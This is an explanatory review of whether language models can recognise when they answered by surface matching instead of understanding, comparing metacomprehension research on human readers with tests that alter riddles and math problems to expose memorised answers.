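# Can language models tell when they answered by surface matching rather than understanding?

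## What it means for a model to know how it got an answer

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous body of writing to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it answers questions by making that prediction repeatedly. It gets some answers right by responding to what the question asks, and others by reproducing an answer from similar training text. Whether a model can tell which way it reached an answer is a question about machine self-knowledge. Educational psychologists have long studied the human counterpart, since readers often believe they have understood a text when they have not.

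Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, illustrate the difference between surface matching and understanding with a well-known riddle. A cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays for three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is the name of his horse. They then changed one word, so that the cowboy leaves on Monday. The altered version needs no trick, because three days after Friday is Monday. A model that still replies "Friday is the horse" has answered the original riddle from its training data. Nine language models solved 84.9% of genuine riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones.

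### Surface matching and understanding

Surface matching means answering a question based on its resemblance to familiar material, so that the answer stays the same when the content that matters changes, as in the horse example.

Understanding is a broad term, which philosophers have tied to seeing how things connect. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) applies such accounts to models, looking for internal features that work as concepts do in people. A narrower definition is enough for a test. An answer shows understanding if it follows the content of the question and holds up across rewordings, altered conditions and new uses of the same idea.

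Put that way, the contrast is something one can check by editing questions. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), researchers collected school mathematics problems that a model had solved without writing out any reasoning. They changed one number in each problem, which should change the answer. Separately, they reworded each problem and kept the numbers, which should not. With ten tries per problem, the largest model they tested in this way, R1-Qwen-32B, still produced the old answer to 32% of the altered English problems, and it solved 81% of the reworded ones. When it could write out its reasoning, the figures were 20% and 99%. (About a tenth of the number changes left the right answer as it was, so the 32% and the 20% somewhat overstate the matching.)

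Rewording a question catches verbatim recall, but it would not catch every kind of surface matching. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) uses rewording to test for recall, since a model that relies on familiar phrasing should become less accurate when the phrasing changes but the required knowledge does not. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes a looser kind of success, which it calls comprehension, based on associations between words that survive a paraphrase and involve no step-by-step working. One of its examples is a multiple-choice question about where Sammy might go to be where the people are. The link between "people" and "populated" is enough to find the correct answer, "populated areas", in almost any wording. To expose the association, one would have to change what Sammy wants, for example to getting away from people,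 and see whether the answer changes.

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, argue that matching and understanding are ends of a scale, and that a model's position on it depends on how much of the preceding text determines each new word. If a short recent stretch is enough, the model can learn small steps and chain them into solutions it never saw. If the next word depends on a long stretch, the model is closer to recognizing a whole pattern. They trained copies of one small model to solve equations, varying how often each copy wrote down the current state of the equation. Copies that never wrote it down did no better than a copy that gave the answer with no working. Copies that wrote it down after every operation were more accurate, but they were also easier to derail when the researchers inserted a random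 operation into the working.

A model can also fall at different points on the scale for different questions. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes agents that combine pockets of memorization with real understanding. The label "matched" or "understood" therefore applies to an individual answer rather than to the model as a whole, and whoever runs the test has to choose where to divide the scale and state that choice.

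### Four kinds of answer

Whether an answer is right is a separate question from whether it came from matching or understanding. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, discuss an example that shows the difference. Someone wants to go to a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, because short distances go with walking in the text they learned from, but the car has to be at the car wash. A few variations on the question cover all four combinations of right or wrong answers with matching or understanding.

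| | From surface matching | From understanding |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | The car wash is 5 kilometers away. "Drive", because that is far. | The car wash is 50 meters away. "Drive", because the car has to be there. |
| **Wrong** | The car wash is 50 meters away. "Walk", because that is near. | The car wash is 50 meters away. "Walk", because the model wrongly assumes that the staff collect the car. |

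Ordinary grading identifies wrong answers but doesn't show whether a model reached a right answer by understanding or by surface matching. In the altered riddle that Fascendini and colleagues gave the models, the cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday. Their main scoring accepts "the horse is called Sunday" as correct, since nothing in the story rules it out. A model could therefore get full marks by reciting the solution to the original riddle.

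Hu and colleagues found signs of the same thing on a larger scale. They asked models which of two similar scientists fit a description. One fact in the description decided the answer, such as never having won the Nobel Prize in Physics. In separate conversations, they asked whether that fact was true of each scientist. DeepSeek V3.2, without extended reasoning, chose the right scientist on 1,836 of 2,925 questions, but it got both supporting facts right for only 62% of those choices. Some of the other correct choices may have been guesses, since guessing would be right half the time. On 51 questions, the model had both facts backwards, so following them would have led to the wrong scientist, but it still chose the right one on 30 of them. The other 21 may belong in the bottom right of the table, as consistent uses of false information.

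Why not simply ask the model how sure it is? Because a perfect judge of correctness would give both cells of the top row the same rating. Hu and colleagues offer a simplified picture of how an answer arises, and it makes the point exact. They treat the probability of an answer as a weighted sum over the routes that lead to it. Suppose there are two routes, one from distance, with weight $w$, and one from the need for the car, with weight $1-w$, and suppose that each route settles the answer completely. At 5 kilometers both lead to "drive", so

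$$P(\text{drive}) = w \cdot 1 + (1-w) \cdot 1 = 1,$$

whatever $w$ is. At 50 meters the distance route leads to "walk", and $P(\text{drive})$ falls to $1-w$. Changing the question reveals a weight that no amount of confidence in the first answer could have shown.

A model might be slightly less confident in answers it reached by surface matching, in which case its confidence would give some indirect evidence of how it reached them. Or it might be most confident in answers it has memorized. Stated confidence also doesn't always distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the scientist questions, DeepSeek V3.2 without extended reasoning gave its right and wrong answers the same average confidence, about 85 out of 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at its low reasoning setting did much better, averaging 97 for right answers and 76 for wrong ones.

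Asking a model whether its answer is right is a different test from asking whether its answer would have changed if the question had changed, and researchers can score the second test directly. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model Gemma-3-27B explained a short piece of code that picks a random number. The model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses when the code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", which does not change what the code does. If the researchers then ask the model whether renaming the inputs would change its description, the correct reply is yes, however confident the model was. They count an edit as having an effect if it changes the rate of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it changes the rate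 by 15 points or less.

The procedure works just as well on right answers as on wrong ones like Gemma's. The reply "mine would have stayed the same" counts as an admission of matching when the edit changes the correct answer, and "mine would have changed" counts as one when the edit only changes the wording. Karvonen and colleagues also collected open-ended explanations of why a model behaved as it did, but they do not use these as the standard of truth because many are probably partly wrong.

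### What researchers can observe in a model

A model reads and writes text in pieces called tokens. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software uses these probabilities to pick the next token. The probabilities also give one measure of the model's confidence. For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. Another measure is the confidence the model states in words, such as "I'm 70% sure". Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, report that token probabilities usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does.

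A language model turns each token into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, which pass through a series of layers. In models whose files are public, researchers can read and overwrite these states. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), for instance, researchers scrambled what a model had read and written, then restored the original hidden state at a single position, the line break just after the answer. This brought back much of the model's original confidence, while restoring the state one position later had no effect. Information about confidence is therefore located at an identifiable place inside the model, and researchers can look for information about surface matching in the same way.

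Many current models write a reasoning trace, which is working that comes before the final answer. Nwadike and colleagues explain that this helps because a single pass through the layers has a fixed length, so it cannot carry out a search that might need any number of steps. A model that writes down intermediate results can build on them for as long as the problem requires. But the trace is itself output, and it may not be a record of how the model got its answer. In the multilingual study, models could often solve the easier problems with the trace removed entirely.

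Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, can teach a model to make judgments about itself. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to say how their answer would change if a particular cue were removed from the prompt. Training can also alter the behavior being described, so a description that was true of the old model may be false of the new one. The researchers compare the model's statements with the behavior of both the old and new models.

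All of this is meant to study monitoring, which means judging one's own knowledge or performance, as distinct from performing the task. A weak model could answer most questions by matching and still be an excellent monitor if it flagged each of those answers, while a strong model that understood nearly everything might be unable to pick out the few answers it matched. Steyvers and Peters also separate two ways in which monitoring can be good. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so answers given with 75% confidence are right 75% of the time. Sensitivity means that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, which can be true even of a model that is overconfident throughout.

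### Whether the contrast is sound

The most serious objection is that people match patterns too. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave everyday reasoning problems to 142 people and 46 models. In one follow-up problem, coffee is on the table, someone turns on the stove, and participants had to say whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. People chose "colder" 79% of the time. When the problem mentioned stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% did. Models made similar errors. Inside the models, the components that reacted to incidental details, such as which object was on the table, contributed more to the human-like answers than those that reacted to the relationship being tested. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday reasoning relies heavily on pattern matching in both people and models, and that any standard that denies models can reason for this reason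 would also deny that people can.

Højer (2025) objects in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* that researchers define reasoning in models loosely, sometimes as logical and systematic thinking and sometimes as an informal process that relies on intuition and experience. If the word covers both, saying that a model did or did not reason tells us very little. Fascendini and colleagues raise a further objection, against their own argument, that matching may be perfectly rational. If questions worded like riddles nearly always contain a trick, looking for one is sensible.

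These are good arguments against drawing a line between real reasoners and mere pattern matchers. They do not touch the narrower contrast, which needs only a difference in how answers respond to changes in content. The stew result is a case of exactly that difference. On the coffee problem most people's answers followed the location of the cup, and on the stew problem hardly anyone's did, so the label "surface matching" fits the stew answers whether a person or a program gave them. A sensible bet can also be a matched answer. (The vocabulary can confuse here. Studdiford and Lupyan use "content" for details that should make no difference, such as coffee or stew. The content that matters, in the definition above, is closer to what they call abstraction.)

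Højer's own proposal points the same way. He suggests measuring how stable a model's output is under edits that preserve the logic of a question. If $p(\cdot \mid x)$ is the model's distribution over next tokens after the text $x$, and $t$ is such an edit, the requirement is

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(p(\cdot \mid x),\; p(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \le \varepsilon,$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. This captures the rewording half of the definition. It cannot be the whole, because a program that answered "Monday" to everything would pass perfectly. Højer's other measure, the probability that the model gives to a conclusion that follows by a logical rule, would catch that program, and so would any edit that changes the right answer. He holds that such numbers show only how stable the model's predictions are, and not that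 it reasons. The test requires nothing more.

Someone still has to decide which changes matter, and people may disagree when a question is loosely worded. A model that has memorized both the original riddle and the altered one will also pass, so the definition requires new uses of an idea, not just one familiar variant. Similar behavior can come from different internal processes, so a label based on editing questions describes how the answer changes, not the process that produced it.

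Even if all reasoning were pattern matching, it would still be worth knowing whether the reasoner can notice a bad match. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that people can step back and notice their mistakes. But when they showed a second group of participants the questions those participants had answered incorrectly, many got them wrong again, and some wrote justifications for the wrong answer.

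## How well readers judge their own understanding, and on what cues

Psychologists call a reader's monitoring of their own understanding metacomprehension, and they study it mainly in two ways. In one, people read several texts, rate how well they understood each, and take a test on each. In the other, researchers plant an error in a text and see who notices. Readers do badly at both, largely because they judge their understanding by signs that have little to do with it.

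### The standard experiment

Maki and Berry (1984) and Glenberg and Epstein (1985) established the first method. A reader gets a set of short texts, often five or six, on subjects such as volcanoes, antibiotics and monetary policy. The reader rates their understanding of each text, or predicts how many of five questions about it they will answer correctly. Depending on the study, they do this right after each text or after reading all of them. They then take a test on each text without looking back at it. In the better tests, the answers aren't stated in the text, so the reader has to infer them.

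Finally, researchers correlate ratings with scores separately for each reader. If they pooled all the readers, a correlation would appear whenever more confident readers also scored higher, even if nobody could tell which texts they had understood. The correlation within a single reader measures relative accuracy, which is what Steyvers and Peters call sensitivity, applied to texts instead of answers.

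A common measure of relative accuracy is gamma, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to +1. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors*, give the formula as

$$G = \frac{N_c - N_d}{N_c + N_d},$$

where $N_c$ is the number of pairs that ratings and performance put in the same order, and $N_d$ is the number that they put in opposite orders. Here is an invented reader with four texts.

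| Text | Predicted score out of 5 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes | 5 | 3 |
| Antibiotics | 4 | 4 |
| Ice ages | 3 | 1 |
| Monetary policy | 2 | 2 |

Four texts make six pairs. The reader expected to do better on volcanoes than on ice ages, and did, so that pair counts toward $N_c$. The reader also expected to do better on volcanoes than on antibiotics but did worse, so that pair counts toward $N_d$, as does the pair of ice ages and monetary policy. The other three pairs count toward $N_c$, so gamma is $(4-2)/(4+2)$, or about .33.

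This reader is also overconfident, having predicted 14 right answers and given 10. Lowering every prediction by one point would remove the overconfidence but leave gamma at .33, because the order of the texts would be the same.

Gamma ignores pairs of texts with equal ratings or equal scores. It is therefore undefined for a reader who gives every text the same rating, and researchers have to leave that reader out. Many studies of reading use Pearson's correlation instead, since a score out of five carries more information than a mark of right or wrong.

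### How accurate readers are

Glenberg and Epstein gave university students 15 passages to read. Matuschak (2023), in reading notes on their paper *Calibration of comprehension*, describes three experiments, each of which tried to rule out an explanation for the students' poor judgment of their own understanding. In the first, some students rated each passage immediately and others waited until they had read them all. In the second, the researchers showed some students sample questions and answers for the first three texts, in case the students had misjudged how hard the questions would be. This made no significant difference. In the third, students rated their understanding, tried some inference questions, and then predicted again how they would do. Their first ratings had a correlation of −.04 with their performance, which is no better than guessing. The correlation was .33 for their judgments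 of how they had just done on the questions and .38 for their revised predictions.

Later studies have found some accuracy without this kind of practice, though not much. Griffin, Wiley and Thiede (2019), in *The Effects of Comprehension-Test Expectancies on Metacomprehension Accuracy*, cite several reviews that put the average correlation at around .27. The handbook chapter *Improving students' metacomprehension accuracy* gives the same figure for readers who receive no special instructions or activities. A 2020 meta-analysis by Prinz, Golke and Wittwer found .24.

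The most recent large meta-analysis, published by Yang, Luo and colleagues in 2022, found an even lower average correlation. It covered 115 studies, including tests of ways to improve readers' judgments. Without such help, the weighted average was .178, according to Beijing Normal University's *BNU Researchers published their research results in Review of Educational Research* (2022).

What do these numbers mean in practice? If there are no ties, a gamma of $G$ means that a reader puts a share $(1+G)/2$ of the pairs in the right order. A gamma of .27 corresponds to about 64 pairs in 100, and .178 corresponds to 59. Tossing a coin would get 50. (The reviews mix gamma with Pearson's correlation, so the conversion is rough.)

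People can judge simpler kinds of learning far more accurately. For lists of word pairs, their relative accuracy can be nearly perfect under the right conditions. Someone who has to remember that "dog" goes with "spoon" can look at "dog" and see whether "spoon" comes to mind, which is nearly the same task as the test. Readers can't check their understanding of a text this directly, because there is no fixed list of questions that a person who understands it should be able to answer.

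Averages also hide large differences between readers. Organizations that write health leaflets sometimes ask panels of patients whether a draft is understandable. Chadwick (2023), in *Metacomprehension Accuracy of Health-Related Information*, points out that earlier research gives reasons to doubt this practice. The link between judged and tested understanding is limited on average, and its size and direction vary considerably between individuals, so some readers give higher ratings to the texts they understood less well. With only five or six texts per reader, though, part of that variation must be chance.

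The choice of texts also affects how accurately readers judge their understanding. Students who read six extracts from social psychology could barely tell which ones they had understood best, while students whose extracts came from several branches of psychology were as accurate as readers usually are. The two groups did equally well on the tests and gave similar ratings on average. Readers probably confuse similar texts in memory, which makes it hard to rate one above another.

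### Readers who miss planted errors

The second method avoids correlations by using texts that contradict themselves. Such a text does not make sense as a whole, so a reader who finds nothing wrong with it has failed to understand something without noticing.

In *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, Markman (1979) gave children short essays containing inconsistencies. Even 12-year-olds judged a sizable proportion of the essays comprehensible, although the inconsistencies seemed obvious. The children remembered the information when asked, were capable of the logic required, and weren't generally reluctant to question the experimenter. Markman concluded that to notice an inconsistency, a child has to store both statements, draw any inference that connects them, hold the results in mind together and compare them. Children who could do all this did not do it spontaneously. *What Causes Children's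 Failures to Detect Inconsistencies in Text* attributes more of the failure to the first step, where children often don't represent the two statements well enough to compare them.

Readers who don't report a planted error may still have noticed it. In *Comprehension Monitoring and the Error Detection Paradigm*, Winograd and Johnston (1980) asked 20 sixth graders to act as consultants on four stories that other sixth graders had supposedly written. Each story contained a sentence that didn't belong. After each story, the researchers asked up to ten increasingly pointed questions, such as "Did everything make sense?" Five of the nine good readers and two of the eleven poor readers mentioned all four errors. Winograd and Johnston could not tell whether the others had missed errors or just not mentioned them. They suspected that a child might keep quiet because calling a story unintelligible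 could reflect badly on the child's own reading.

Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, dealt with much of this problem by telling 94 university students that the texts might contain contradictions and asking them to find any. The contradictory sentences were always next to each other, at the end of the text. One passage said that Americans often change which party and candidate they prefer, and the next sentence explained why their opinions are stable. After each text, students rated their understanding from 1 to 4. The researchers counted an illusion of knowing when a student missed the contradiction but still gave a 3 or 4.

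The illusion was much more common in some versions of the texts than in others.

| How the last sentence presented the contradiction | One-paragraph text | Three-paragraph text |
|---|---|---|
| As something already established ("this stability") | 6% | 23% |
| As a new conclusion ("thus stabilizing political opinions") | 15% | 51% |

Glenberg and colleagues attribute the difference between the rows to how readers connect sentences. The phrase "this stability" refers back to something, so readers look for it and find frequent changes instead. A new conclusion has nothing earlier to match, so readers add it to what they have already read. Extra paragraphs give readers more places to attach the last sentence without a conflict. The extra paragraphs did not seem to make students more hesitant to report problems, since students flagged the final sentences of texts without a contradiction about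 equally often at both lengths (15% and 19%).

Students' ratings were a poor guide to who had missed a contradiction. Across all four conditions, students rated their understanding at 3 or 4 in 80% of cases where they found the contradiction and 68% where they missed it. These figures need careful interpretation, because a student who finds a contradiction might reasonably say either that they understood the passage well or that it made no sense.

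In an earlier, unpublished experiment, the same researchers used a longer text in which one sentence contradicted something readers could infer from earlier passages. About 95% of readers said they were confident they understood the passage with the contradiction. When the researchers interviewed them afterward, none said they had noticed the contradiction and kept quiet. This makes it less likely that Winograd and Johnston's worry explains the illusion in adults.

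Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers stay confident despite a failure like this because they do not actively check their understanding. They assume that they understand until something interrupts them, such as an unfamiliar technical term. This takes little effort and usually works on familiar subjects. It fails when a misunderstanding produces no interruption, and readers new to a subject may be the least able to detect a misunderstanding.

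Readers may also ignore or explain away a contradiction to preserve an interpretation they have already formed. In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, Otero and Kintsch (1992) asked people to recall short paragraphs containing contradictory statements. Those who had missed the contradiction often recalled only one of the statements, recalled neither, or explained the conflict away. Otero and Kintsch reproduced these results in a computer model of reading by exaggerating the extra weight that readers normally give to important statements.

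Readers can miss an error even when they have taken in the facts needed to catch it. In *Text validation*, readers who had to judge whether sentences were consistent with what came before overlooked almost half of the inconsistencies. When the researcher turned the same sentences into explicit questions, readers were about as accurate on the inconsistent ones as on the consistent ones.

The same thing can happen with a single sentence. In 1981, Erickson and Mattson reported that most people asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" answer "two", although they know that Noah built the ark. This is a clear human case of surface matching, since replacing Noah with Moses leaves the answer unchanged. The illusion persists even when people can choose "can't be answered" and stand to lose money if they are wrong. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* reports that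 people also accept a question about Louis Armstrong's famous line on first setting foot on the moon, despite knowing that he was a jazz musician.

People who miss the wrong name in a question may still sense that something is off. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) reports that the error lowers people's confidence even when they have very little chance to deliberate. Both their accuracy and how much their confidence reflected the error tended to depend on how close the wrong name was in meaning to the right one. Confidence ratings can therefore reflect a conflict that doesn't show in the answer, at least in short questions with one wrong word.

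### Wording, stated ideas and the situation

The psychologist Walter Kintsch distinguished three levels of what a reader takes away from a text, which help explain why ratings of whole texts go wrong. The surface level is memory for the exact words. The textbase is memory for the individual ideas the text states. The situation model is the reader's picture of what the text is about, which combines the stated ideas with one another and with what the reader already knows.

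Suppose a text says that engineers closed a dam in March and that the wells downstream ran dry in June. A reader with only the surface level could recognize those sentences. A reader with the textbase could say when the wells ran dry, even if the question used different words. Only a reader with a situation model could see that the river had been feeding the wells, and predict that the wells would probably have kept some water if the engineers had left the dam half open.

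Only the situation model is understanding in the sense defined in the previous section, because only it lets a reader handle altered conditions. Yet readers can easily check the surface level and the textbase. If the dates and phrases come back readily, the text feels familiar and manageable, and a high rating seems justified. That rating may be quite accurate about memory but nearly useless as a measure of understanding. How much a reader can repeat just after reading is also a poor sign of what they will be able to do later, because the surface level and textbase fade faster than the situation model.

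Griffin and colleagues tested this by giving every reader one test on memory for details and one on inferences. Among readers who expected a memory test or did not know what kind of test to expect, ratings predicted memory scores better than inference scores. Among readers who expected to draw inferences, ratings predicted inference scores better. In a later experiment, the expectation made a difference even when readers learned the type of test only after they had finished reading, so it must have changed how they judged the texts rather than how they read them. Readers had useful evidence of their understanding available, but by default they relied on other cues.

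A study can therefore measure the wrong kind of monitoring without anyone noticing. Wiley, Griffin and Thiede (2005), in *Putting the Comprehension in Metacomprehension*, argue that researchers need to reconsider what they mean by comprehension, and that the kind of text may matter more than the field had recognized. If a text is just a list of facts, it gives readers little situation to model, and even a well-designed test of it will mostly measure memory. *Improving students' metacomprehension accuracy* treats judging what one remembers and judging what one understands as distinct abilities. The same change in procedure can improve either one and worsen the other.

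### Judging by cues

The National Research Council's *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994) describes growing evidence that the feeling of understanding does not directly measure how much a person has understood. In many situations, a person's subjective experience of knowing or remembering is an inference, so it can be wrong.

In 1997, the psychologist Asher Koriat developed this idea into a general theory, the cue-utilization account. On his view, people can't directly access how well they have learned something. They estimate it from cues, which can be any information that seems relevant, such as how easily something comes to mind. The estimate is accurate when the cues predict test performance well. When a lot comes to mind but most of it is wrong, people have an illusion of knowing.

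The account has a simple mathematical core. Imagine that a reader relies on a single cue $C$, so that the reader's judgment $J$ is related to the test score $T$ only through that cue. With ordinary linear correlations,

$$r_{JT} = r_{JC} \times r_{CT}.$$

A reader's relative accuracy depends on how closely the reader follows a cue and how well that cue predicts test scores. If a reader follows topic familiarity at .8, and familiarity correlates with test scores at only .3, relative accuracy is the product of the two, .24. These inputs are made up, but the result is about what the meta-analyses find. Following familiarity perfectly would raise this reader's accuracy only to .3, while switching to a cue that predicts the test at .7, and still following it at .8, would raise it to .56.

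Griffin and colleagues divide cues according to whether they come from the experience of learning. Those that don't, called heuristic cues, include how interesting or familiar the topic is, how good the reader generally is at this kind of task, and features of the page such as text length or font size. As a rough test, if the reader could have given the same rating after only a glance at the text, the rating can't reflect anything that happened while they were reading it.

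Experience-based cues come from trying to understand a text. A reader may notice that an explanation is coherent, that they can easily summarize the text some time after reading it, or that they can't see how a stated conclusion follows from it. These cues reflect the situation model, so they better predict performance on a test that requires inferences. Being able to repeat a detail word for word is also an experience-based cue, but it is weak evidence about the situation model.

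Ease of reading is harder to classify as a good or bad cue. Unlike interest in the topic, it arises only while reading, but readers can find the sentences easy without following the argument. They also tend to conclude that they are learning little when the work feels hard, although effort may just as well mean that they are building connections.

In 2010, Thiede and colleagues asked readers what they had based their ratings on. Most mentioned heuristic cues or how much they could remember, and judgments based on such cues predicted comprehension test scores less accurately. Jaeger and Wiley found in 2014 that readers who said they used cues from the situation model were better at predicting their relative scores on inference tests, but not on memory tests. Koriat's account predicts this pattern, since how good a cue is depends on the test. The evidence relies partly on readers' reports of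 which cues they used, and those reports may be wrong.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People misjudge their understanding of everyday objects too. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zippers, flush toilets and cylinder locks. After giving detailed, step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

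A loss of confidence after a difficult task does not fully explain the drop. People's ratings of their knowledge fell less when they had to name the capitals of countries, and little or not at all when they had to describe the plots of films or procedures such as baking a cake. Most people can tell whether they know a film's plot, perhaps because they have often had to recount one, whereas they seldom have to explain how a lock works. Rozenblit and Keil also suggest that people mistake what they can see for what they know. Someone holding a zipper can see its parts and work out on the spot how it works, so they may think they could explain it from memory.

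The first rating reflects familiarity with the object, and the second reflects an attempt to use the knowledge. The judgments of Glenberg and Epstein's students improved in the same way after they had tried some questions, and several methods of improving readers' judgments work by prompting such an attempt before the rating.

### Whether better learners are better judges

Glenberg and Epstein (1987), in *Inexpert calibration of comprehension*, gave 16 texts on physics and music theory to students who had taken varying amounts of coursework in the two subjects. Students with more expertise in a subject were worse at telling which texts in that subject they had understood, but students were good at judging across subjects. This would make sense if they were relying on a belief such as "I'm good at physics", which helps in comparing a physics text with a music text but not in comparing two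 physics texts.

Writers on the subject cited this result for almost 20 years as evidence that experts judge their understanding less accurately than novices, but one study of physics and music students is weak evidence for a general rule. Jee, Wiley and Griffin (2006) reopened the question in *Expertise and the Illusion of Comprehension*.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues used far more data, although not from texts. They collected results from 43 experiments in which people studied words, word pairs or images, predicted how likely they were to remember each one, and later tried to recall them. For each of 2,406 people, they calculated gamma and the share of items recalled. People who recalled more were slightly worse at predicting which items they would recall. The correlation between the two measures was −.10, and it was negative in 31 of the 43 experiments.

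They used recall tests because multiple-choice tests would have distorted the comparison between good and poor learners. A poor learner may correctly predict that they won't know an item and then guess the right answer, so the prediction counts as wrong. Because poor learners guess more often, their monitoring appears worse than it is, which gives good learners an apparent advantage. Earlier studies with recognition tests had found this advantage.

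Hu, Zhao and colleagues favor underconfidence as the explanation. Strong learners remembered more of the items they had expected to forget. Two further experiments, with 102 and 481 participants, gave similar results. The effect of −.10 is evidence against the idea that monitoring automatically improves with ability. But it is tiny and concerns memory for separate items, so it doesn't show that good readers judge their understanding badly. Limited capacity does seem to impair some readers' monitoring. Griffin and colleagues (2008) found that people with low working memory relied on heuristic cues and judged their understanding of texts less accurately.

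### Whether the tests are to blame

Low correlations could also come from poor measurement. With only five questions per text, luck has a large effect on the score, so even a reader who judged their own understanding perfectly would appear to misjudge it.

It is possible to work out how large the effect could be. Suppose a reader's real chance of answering a question correctly is 70% on half of the texts and 40% on the other half, and the reader knows exactly which texts are which. The real chances have a variance of $0.15^2 = 0.0225$. With five questions per text, luck adds a variance of 0.045 to the scores. Over many texts, this perfect judge would reach a correlation of only

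$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0225}{0.0225 + 0.045}} \approx .58.$$

With 20 questions per text, the highest possible value would rise to .82. If five questions per text is typical, an average of .27 is nearly half the maximum, and readers judge their own understanding a good deal better than they appear to from the raw number. Noise in the ratings, or multiple-choice questions that readers can guess, would lower the maximum further.

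In a related criticism, Dunlosky and Lipko (2007) argue in *Metacomprehension* that the most common method of studying readers' judgments may itself limit how accurate those judgments can appear. They present evidence that people can judge their understanding very accurately with a different method. A single rating for a whole text can't show which parts a reader thinks they understood. A reader may have understood four of its five main ideas and know which one they missed, but the test may happen to concentrate on that idea.

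Poor measurement explains some of readers' low accuracy, then, but it can't explain all of it. Luck alone would have to account for about 93% of the variation in a reader's scores to reduce a perfect judge's accuracy to .27. The results of Griffin and colleagues are also hard to explain by poor measurement. If inference tests were merely noisier than memory tests, ratings should have predicted memory scores better in every group, but they predicted inference scores better when readers expected inference questions. Students who read similar psychology texts judged their understanding less accurately than the other group, even though their scores varied about as much from text to text. In one condition, half of the students missed a contradiction between neighboring sentences and gave themselves a high rating, which the length of the test can't explain.

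## Finding out which answers came from surface matching

To check a model's judgment of how it reached an answer, researchers need to label the answer "matched" or "understood". The answer alone doesn't show which label is right, but they can infer it by changing the question, checking whether it was in the model's training data, asking experts to read the model's working, or examining its hidden states.

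### Changing the question

The most common approach pairs a familiar question with a matched variant, a version that looks almost the same but needs a different answer. The question about Moses and the ark is a matched variant of an ordinary question about Noah.

Early tests of chatbots borrowed questions of this type from psychology. These tests are mostly of historical interest now, because the web has many explanations of the Moses question, and a model that points out the wrong name may be repeating one of them.

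In June 2026, Fascendini and colleagues published a more direct test, which includes the altered cowboy riddle. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, three girls share one umbrella on the way to school and none of them gets wet, because it isn't raining. In the variant, it is raining and they have three umbrellas. In another original, the safest of three doors leads to a lion that hasn't eaten in three years and must therefore be dead. In the variant, the lion has gone without food for only three days, but another door leads to an empty room.

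Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each, in separate conversations and without extended reasoning. They had to give one definitive answer and explain it in a sentence. Another model graded the answers and noted whether each one relied on a trick or took the question literally. A person independently graded 240 of the responses and agreed closely with the grading model. A group of 100 adults also answered six questions each, half of them genuine riddles.

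| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Every model did worse on the altered riddles, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on genuine riddles and the worst on altered ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 10 points. People did better on the altered riddles, but this comparison shows less than it seems to. The researchers discarded answers from participants who already knew a riddle, so the remaining participants had no old answer to repeat, whereas the models had probably read many of the riddles.

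For labeling, the kind of mistake matters more than the number of mistakes, and a grader who records only "wrong" loses that information. About 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. A model might repeat the solution to the original riddle, which is matching to a particular text, or it might invent a new trick because the question sounds like a riddle, which is matching to a genre.

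In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) made 158 pairs of short text problems in Chinese, mostly at elementary-school level, and 57 pairs with images. The variant in each pair had to differ from the original as little as possible, but need a completely different solution and have only one reasonable answer. In one original, two cars 300 kilometers apart drive toward each other, and the question is when they will meet. In the variant, they drive away from each other, so they never meet.

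Across 23 models, accuracy on the text problems fell by an average of 52 points. DeepSeek-R1 solved 86% of the originals and 23% of the variants. The models might have taken the odd wording for a typing error and answered the question the user probably meant. Yan and colleagues tested this by telling the models that the problem was correct and that they should follow its literal meaning. The average drop was still 47 points, so assumed typing errors explain only a little of it, although OpenAI's o1 improved from 30% to 41% on the variants. About a fifth of the text variants have no solution, and DeepSeek-R1 recognized fewer than a tenth of these. Some of those failures may occur because models avoid telling the user that a question has no answer, which is a different problem from surface matching.

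In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote two new versions of each of 279 difficult competition problems. Both versions have new answers, but the original method still solves the simple one. The hard one looks about as similar to the original problem but needs a different method.

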